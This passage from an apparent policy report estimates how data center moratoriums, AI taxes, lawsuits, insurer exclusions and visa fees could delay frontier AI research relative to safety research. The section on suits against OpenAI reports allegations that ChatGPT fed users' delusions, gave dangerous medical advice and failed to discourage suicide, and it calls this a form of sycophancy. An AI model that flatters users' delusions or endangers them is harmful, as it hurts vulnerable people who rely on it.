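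Money also became a constraint in the autumn. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to other companies, fell 17 percent in a week in October, and a market crash in November wiped out about $3 trillion. MacCarthy and Klaus think investors were mainly worried that revenue would not justify the spending. They point out that AI shares were already falling weeks before the elections, which some people blamed. Gartner expects only $3.6 trillion in related revenue, compared with the $7 trillion in spending.

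Relae's count ends in September, so the autumn crash cannot explain those 16 cancellations, although some of the five developers that withdrew may already have had trouble raising money. Later counts will be harder to interpret because, although formal refusals leave a public record, a developer that runs out of money may blame local opposition. If investors would have stopped funding a project anyway, a moratorium on it causes no further delay.

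Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes the industry's main shortage as power that arrives on time, rather than customers or capital. That was probably true for most of 2026 but may be less true after the crash.

### How many months a year's wait adds

Nobody has measured how much frontier compute the restrictions have removed. An estimate has to rest on assumptions such as these:

1. Every state that backs a pause imposes one, which exposes 41 percent of planned capacity.
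2. About half of the exposed capacity avoids the delay because it already has permits, would have waited for electricity anyway or moves without losing time. That leaves 20 percent of all planned capacity.
3. This 20 percent opens exactly a year late, and the same happens to each later year's capacity.
4. A frontier developer's compute would otherwise grow 2.2-fold a year, and its new data centers are delayed as often as everyone else's.
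5. The elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is 0.4, and the milestone is 24 months away.

A developer that starts with 100 units of compute would normally have 220 a year later. If 20 percent of the 120 new units are late, it has 196, or 11 percent less. A year after that, the late units have arrived but 20 percent of the next batch is late, so the developer is still 11 percent short. Research effort falls by about 4.5 percent, and reaching the milestone takes 25.1 months.

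That assumes the shortage begins immediately. Builders will finish the sites already under way, so the table also shows what happens if the shortage begins after a year.

| Share of new capacity a year late | Cut in compute | Delay if the shortage starts now | Delay if it starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
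| 41 percent | 22 percent | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |

Whitfill's model gives a longer delay of 1.8 months for the middle row, once algorithms have fully adjusted to the loss. The first two assumptions matter most, and the first probably overstates the effect of the moratoriums, since New York is the only state to have imposed one so far. Frontier developers could also reduce their loss by renting capacity that others had planned to use.

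The current restrictions therefore seem likely to delay a milestone two years away by a few weeks at most. If AI makes human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, refusing a permit in late 2026 will hardly affect when that happens. Restrictions would matter more for later milestones, or if they became national and lasted for years, as restrictions on nuclear plants did.

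### Who would go short of compute

The effect on safety research depends on who loses compute. One view is that a general shortage hurts customers and small research groups before frontier training. The richest companies can outbid everyone else, and Anthropic already seems to limit customers' compute before its own research.

Suppose frontier developers lose no compute, while a safety group with a fixed grant can afford 11 percent less. The two elasticities used earlier for safety research would then give a safety ratio of 0.97 or 0.91 for outside groups.

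MacCarthy and Klaus argue that scarce data centers will make new models more expensive to train and less likely to win customers, so developers will train less and use more of their compute to serve existing customers. As evidence that most businesses don't need better models, they say spending on Anthropic's Fable 5 has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. But Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves AI, so the company has reason to keep training stronger models even if few customers would pay for them.

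Another view is that restrictions slow the largest clusters most, which would favor safety research. Ohio's partial bans start at 25 megawatts, enough to power about 18,000 chips of the H200's generation, and New York's moratorium covers only very large sites. Few places can supply a gigawatt, so the biggest projects are the hardest to move. A safety team that needs a few hundred chips could house them in a small building that these rules don't cover. If capability research lost 11 percent of its compute and safety research lost none, the ratio would be about 1.05.

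If large data centers were scarce, most safety groups would pay more for chips, because they rent them from the companies that run those centers. Some rules would also restrict small buildings. The moratorium proposed in Hollis, for example, starts at 2,500 square feet. Capability research also needs giant clusters less than is often reported, because experiments can run in several smaller buildings.

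Both effects could occur together, but the first seems more likely over the next year or two, while frontier companies can still pay enough to avoid a shortage. The safety ratio would then stay close to 1 inside those companies if managers kept the same split, and would fall a little below 1 outside them. The second effect could become larger if several big states stopped approving very large sites for years.

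### A brake or a substitute for oversight

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West (2026) of the Brookings Institution object to using moratoriums in place of rules and stress the need to hold companies accountable. This objection is serious for AI safety too, because a moratorium does not require anyone to test a model or fix a dangerous one, and developers can keep training models in their existing data centers.

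Supporters value the time that slower construction would provide. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. MacCarthy and Klaus also think that each leading developer spends so much on training because it fears a rival will get ahead, and that this fear will ease if none of them can expand quickly.

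Moratoriums are also more practical than many AI policies. Towns already have the power to refuse a data center, and nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. They are popular, too. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data center construction.

Most voters who oppose data centers want lower bills and quieter neighborhoods, and a developer can offer both without slowing its research. It can pay for its own power plant, use less water and give the town a share of the revenue. A state that wanted safety in return could approve new data centers only for companies that let outsiders test their models. A developer that disliked the condition could build in another state, so this would work much better as a federal rule.

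## Taxes, lawsuits, insurers and visa rules in AI so far

While New York was pausing large data centers, Virginia decided to tax their electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls this tax the first of its kind. Evidence on how taxes affect AI is therefore only a few months old, and evidence on lawsuits, insurance and visa rules is not much better.

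### What the tax proposals cover

A tax can fall on tokens, chips, data centers or training compute. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in August, would tax tokens. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. A company that ran an open-weight model itself would pay only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs (Casar's office, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

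Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would tax data centers above one megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Senator Ron Wyden prefers a tax on what data centers earn. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a "low single-digit" rate and would end several tax breaks for new sites.

On January 15, 2026, the United States began charging a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country but are not meant for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The tariff took effect a day after officials eased exports of the H200 to China and appears to have been a condition of those sales, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Chips used in American data centers are exempt, so the tariff raises costs for Chinese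 developers but not for American ones.

| Tax | What it falls on | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Data center electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force until June 2028 |
| Federal tariff | Advanced chips not for American use | 25 percent | In force |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | 2 or 3 percent at first | Bill in committee |
| Salinas | Data center electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill |
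| Wyden | Data center receipts | Low single-digit percentage | White paper |
| Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50 percent, once, in shares | Bill |

Congress has not passed any of these bills, and they lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors who try again will have an advantage over people who want to regulate AI directly, because, as Faivre and Cen point out, the Senate can pass a tax through budget reconciliation with a simple majority.

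No proposal in the table taxes training compute alone. The same is true of the taxes in Ramzanali (2026), *34 Ways to Tax AI*, although several, such as a tax on cloud computing, would cover some training compute. However, *Data Taxation*, a hackathon proposal, would have taxed the training of large models. The tax was meant to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, and some of the revenue would have funded safety research.

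### How much delay the proposed rates would cause

A data center that drew a gigawatt all year would owe Virginia about $96 million in tax. Using the figures in the last section, building the data center and filling it with chips costs about $50 billion, or $10 billion a year over five years, so the tax adds roughly 1 percent to the yearly cost. If developers responded by using 1 percent less compute, research effort would fall by about 0.4 percent, and a milestone 24 months away would arrive about three days late.

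Virginia's electricity tax also weakens as data centers use more power. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Data centers reach that limit when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant load of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used twice as much, the effective rate would be only 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia also still exempts qualifying data center equipment from its sales tax. At the general rate of 5.3 percent, that exemption is worth about $2 billion on the chips for a one-gigawatt site, as much as the site would pay in electricity tax over 20 years, so on balance the state still subsidizes construction.

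The Wyden proposal would do somewhat more, because it covers computing that a company does for itself. Without this rule, a developer that trained models in its own data center would have no receipts to tax. Committee staff would therefore estimate a minimum from the cost of running the site plus a normal profit. If this worked like a 3 percent tax on all of a developer's compute, the same calculation gives a delay of nine days. The staff say their plan "will not end data center development."

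Casar's tax would affect research only by reducing the money available for it. If a developer spends half its revenue on research and pays the full 3 percent tax out of its research compute budget, that compute would fall by 6 percent and the milestone would come about 18 days later. The delay would be shorter if customers paid part of the tax or investors covered it.

A token tax could even speed up capability research. It makes selling compute to customers less profitable but does not make training more expensive, so a company that uses the same chips for both might move some of them to research. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

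A compute tax has a different weakness, since developers can reduce it by using more efficient algorithms. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a developer that halves the computing operations needed to produce a thousand tokens. A tax on operations would fall by half, but a token tax would stay the same. Irwin, Wu and Barez see this as a reason to prefer a token tax, because a smaller tax bill does not mean that the AI replaces less human work. People who want delay may worry that a compute tax rewards the search for better algorithms, which is part of capability research.

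### Raising money or slowing AI

Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants a tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, object that these aims conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed AI much.

The severity of the conflict depends on how strongly developers respond to the price. The table is based on the assumptions that the pre-tax price stays the same and that developers would spend $100 on compute without the tax.

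| Tax on compute | Compute left (elasticity −1) | Revenue | Compute left (elasticity −2) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 91 percent | $9 | 83 percent | $8 |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | $50 | 25 percent | $25 |
| 300 percent | 25 percent | $75 | 6 percent | $19 |

Economists have found an elasticity close to −1 for research spending in general. At −1, revenue keeps rising with the tax rate, so a government could have both money and delay. In Whitfill's model, the 10 percent tax would postpone milestones by about six weeks and the 100 percent tax by ten and a half months. At −2, revenue peaks at a 100 percent tax and then falls, so further delay would reduce revenue, which is the conflict Gordon and Patel describe. All current proposals set rates so far below these that their sponsors have in effect chosen revenue over delay.

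Taxes on profits would cause even less delay. Gordon and Patel note that a true windfall tax does not reduce the investment that produced the windfall. It would also raise nothing from the leading developers for now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali.

Some economists oppose a compute tax because they expect it to slow AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution and would tax consumers' use of AI instead. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic council at Anthropic.) By contrast, the Cato Institute (2026) quotes Simon Johnson, who won a Nobel prize in economics, calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation.

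### Developers that move abroad

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that an American compute tax would not slow AI worldwide, because investment would go to other countries. The think tank says developers are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has also warned that heavy taxation could push development overseas, according to PYMNTS.

This is a good objection to a high tax in one country, but a weak one to the taxes now proposed. A company is unlikely to move a $50 billion project abroad to save 1 percent, especially if finding power there would delay it by a year. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who warns that blocked data centers will go overseas but also predicts that companies would build in the United States without today's subsidies. If he is right about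 the subsidies, a tax about as large as those subsidies should not drive many companies away.

Moving to another state is easier, and the response to Virginia's tax will show how many developers do so. The tax covers electricity that a data center generates itself, so developers can't avoid it by building a gas plant on site.

A country can make a tax harder to escape by charging for tokens where its residents use them, regardless of where the data center is. But a token tax does not cover training. Wyden's staff propose to tax data centers in space if they serve American customers, but have not decided what to do about those in other countries.

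### Tax breaks for safety research

Salinas's bill has no exemption for research. A safety group with its own small cluster would stay below the one-megawatt threshold, which is enough to power about 700 chips of the H200's generation. A group that rents chips in a large data center would pay its share of the tax through the rental price.

Existing and proposed research exemptions protect capability research as well as safety research, which removes most of the delay a tariff or tax would cause. The chip tariff does not apply to research and development in the United States, and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI systems used in research from a token tax.

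A narrower exemption would raise the safety ratio a little. Suppose a 10 percent compute tax exempts safety research, and capability research uses 9 percent less compute as a result. Capability research slows by about 4 percent, so the ratio is 1.04. But the developer would gain by relabeling capability experiments as safety work, as it would under Larsen and Dean's limit on capability research. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on public safety tests, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much.

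Governments could subsidize safety research instead. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes redirecting America's existing research tax credits towards safety, giving customers a credit for buying safe AI, and spending the money from penalties on public safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25 percent credit for AI security research and responsible development (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on security research than in the previous year and publish its findings.

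Publication is a useful condition because outsiders could see what the public had paid for. The rule about rising spending is easier to abuse. If the credit applied to the whole amount, a company that went from $400 million to $401 million would receive about $100 million, giving it a strong reason to relabel $1 million of other work. A more basic problem is that a credit against income tax does nothing for a company that owes none, so Congress would have to pay the credit in cash or apply it to another tax.

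Spending the revenue on outside safety research would avoid many of these disputes over labels. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Two percent of that would match everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in 2025, and would be more than three times the $10 million that, according to Faivre and Cen, Congress allowed for the government's AI testing center in fiscal 2026. Salinas would spend the money on land conservation, housing, toxic waste, highways and energy technology, and Casar mainly on jobs. Neither mentions AI safety research, though funding it could improve the safety ratio more than the tax itself would.

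### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

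These claims are about a consumer product and do not seek to make OpenAI pay for the risk of training a more capable model. The private suit that comes closest to frontier development was filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week so it could launch the model before a Google product. If a jury accepted that argument, developers would have a reason to test longer before release, but they could keep training in the meantime.

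American courts are deciding such cases under ordinary state law because Congress has not passed an AI liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family sue the chatbot company Character.AI under product liability rules, which can hold a company liable even if it was not negligent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether those rules applied. That same month, California began barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not entitle victims to damages.

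EU liability law will become stricter on December 9, 2026. From then, a directive adopted in 2024 requires EU countries to treat software as a product and make producers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. In very complex cases, courts can presume that the product was defective. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI.

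Under the European rule, a producer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception covers many of the dangers that worry alignment researchers most. A better method for detecting deception in models could therefore increase the liability of every developer, including those that did not help invent it.

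Companies have changed their products since the suits began. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in October 2025 it appointed eight outside experts to advise on users' well-being. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. The companies were also under pressure from a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and from press coverage of the deaths. Some of the resulting work overlaps with alignment, since feeding a user's delusions is a form of sycophancy. But age checks and parental controls don't help researchers learn whether a model would resist human control.

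There is no public sign that these suits have delayed a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic were suspected of holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026, but over hacking and weapons rather than lawsuits. The sums at stake are also modest for the industry. If OpenAI lost a dozen cases at $100 million each, it would owe $1.2 billion, about 13 percent of what it planned to spend on research compute in 2025. Even if it took all of that from one year's research compute, it would lose only about three weeks of progress. A court order to withdraw a product could cost far more, because OpenAI needs ChatGPT's revenue to pay for research.

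### Insurers that exclude AI

Some insurers have refused to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and directors' liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

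Specialist firms are selling the cover that these policies leave out. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system before offering a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a safety standard for AI agents and arranges insurance along with audits against that standard. These arrangements link premiums to evaluation, as theory recommends. But most of the customers are businesses that sell or use AI agents, and they want protection against false statements, leaked data and costly mistakes. The audits therefore create much more demand for tests of everyday reliability than for tests of whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

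Frontier developers can get little insurance compared with what they could owe. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025, though others put the figure lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had copied cost $1.5 billion, five times as much. In the earlier example of a model that causes $100 billion of harm, $300 million would pay 0.3 percent of the damages. The American nuclear industry's shared arrangement provides about $16 billion of cover.

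Governments require insurance for some uses of AI. A company that wants to test driverless cars in California, for instance, must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Neither California's frontier law nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to insure against the harm their models might cause. Insurance has therefore not delayed capability research so far. Given how much coverage insurers can offer today, a requirement would either be too small to matter or large enough to act as a ban.

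The new exclusions could cause more trouble for small safety groups. Universities and government agencies often require contractors to carry liability insurance. A nonprofit that tests models for hacking skills may struggle to buy a policy that covers its main activity, and it does not have billions in reserve to use instead.

### Visa fees and travel limits

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the fall in the latest year. Those already there have mostly stayed. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one. This pattern would slow American capability research only gradually, because companies keep their experienced staff and lose people who would have become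 experienced later.

China has tried to keep its own researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. These restrictions leave American developers with fewer people to hire but help Chinese developers keep their staff, so it is unclear whether they delay the world's first dangerous system. Joint safety work probably suffers more than capability research, because scientists need to meet and build trust to agree on warning signs or shared tests, while Chinese engineers can learn new methods from published papers.

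In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The fee was due to end in September 2026 unless he extended it. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee that December, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce appealed. Twenty states brought a separate challenge.

The $100,000 fee does not apply to foreign students who move to an H-1B visa from inside the country, so AI companies avoid it for many of the people they hire from American universities. When they do have to pay, the fee is tiny relative to their budgets. Anthropic spent an average of more than $100,000 on research and development every three minutes in the first half of 2026.

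Universities and nonprofit research groups are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, but the proclamation did not exempt them from the fee. A university that recruited a postdoctoral researcher from abroad at $70,000 a year would pay more for the petition than for the first year's salary. For a safety nonprofit with an annual budget of $2 million, one fee would take 5 percent of that budget. If its work slowed in proportion while AI companies carried on as before, its safety ratio for the year would be 0.95. The nonprofit could avoid the fee by hiring only people already in the country, opening an office in London, or applying for an extraordinary-ability visa, which does not carry the fee but sets a standard that many junior researchers cannot meet.
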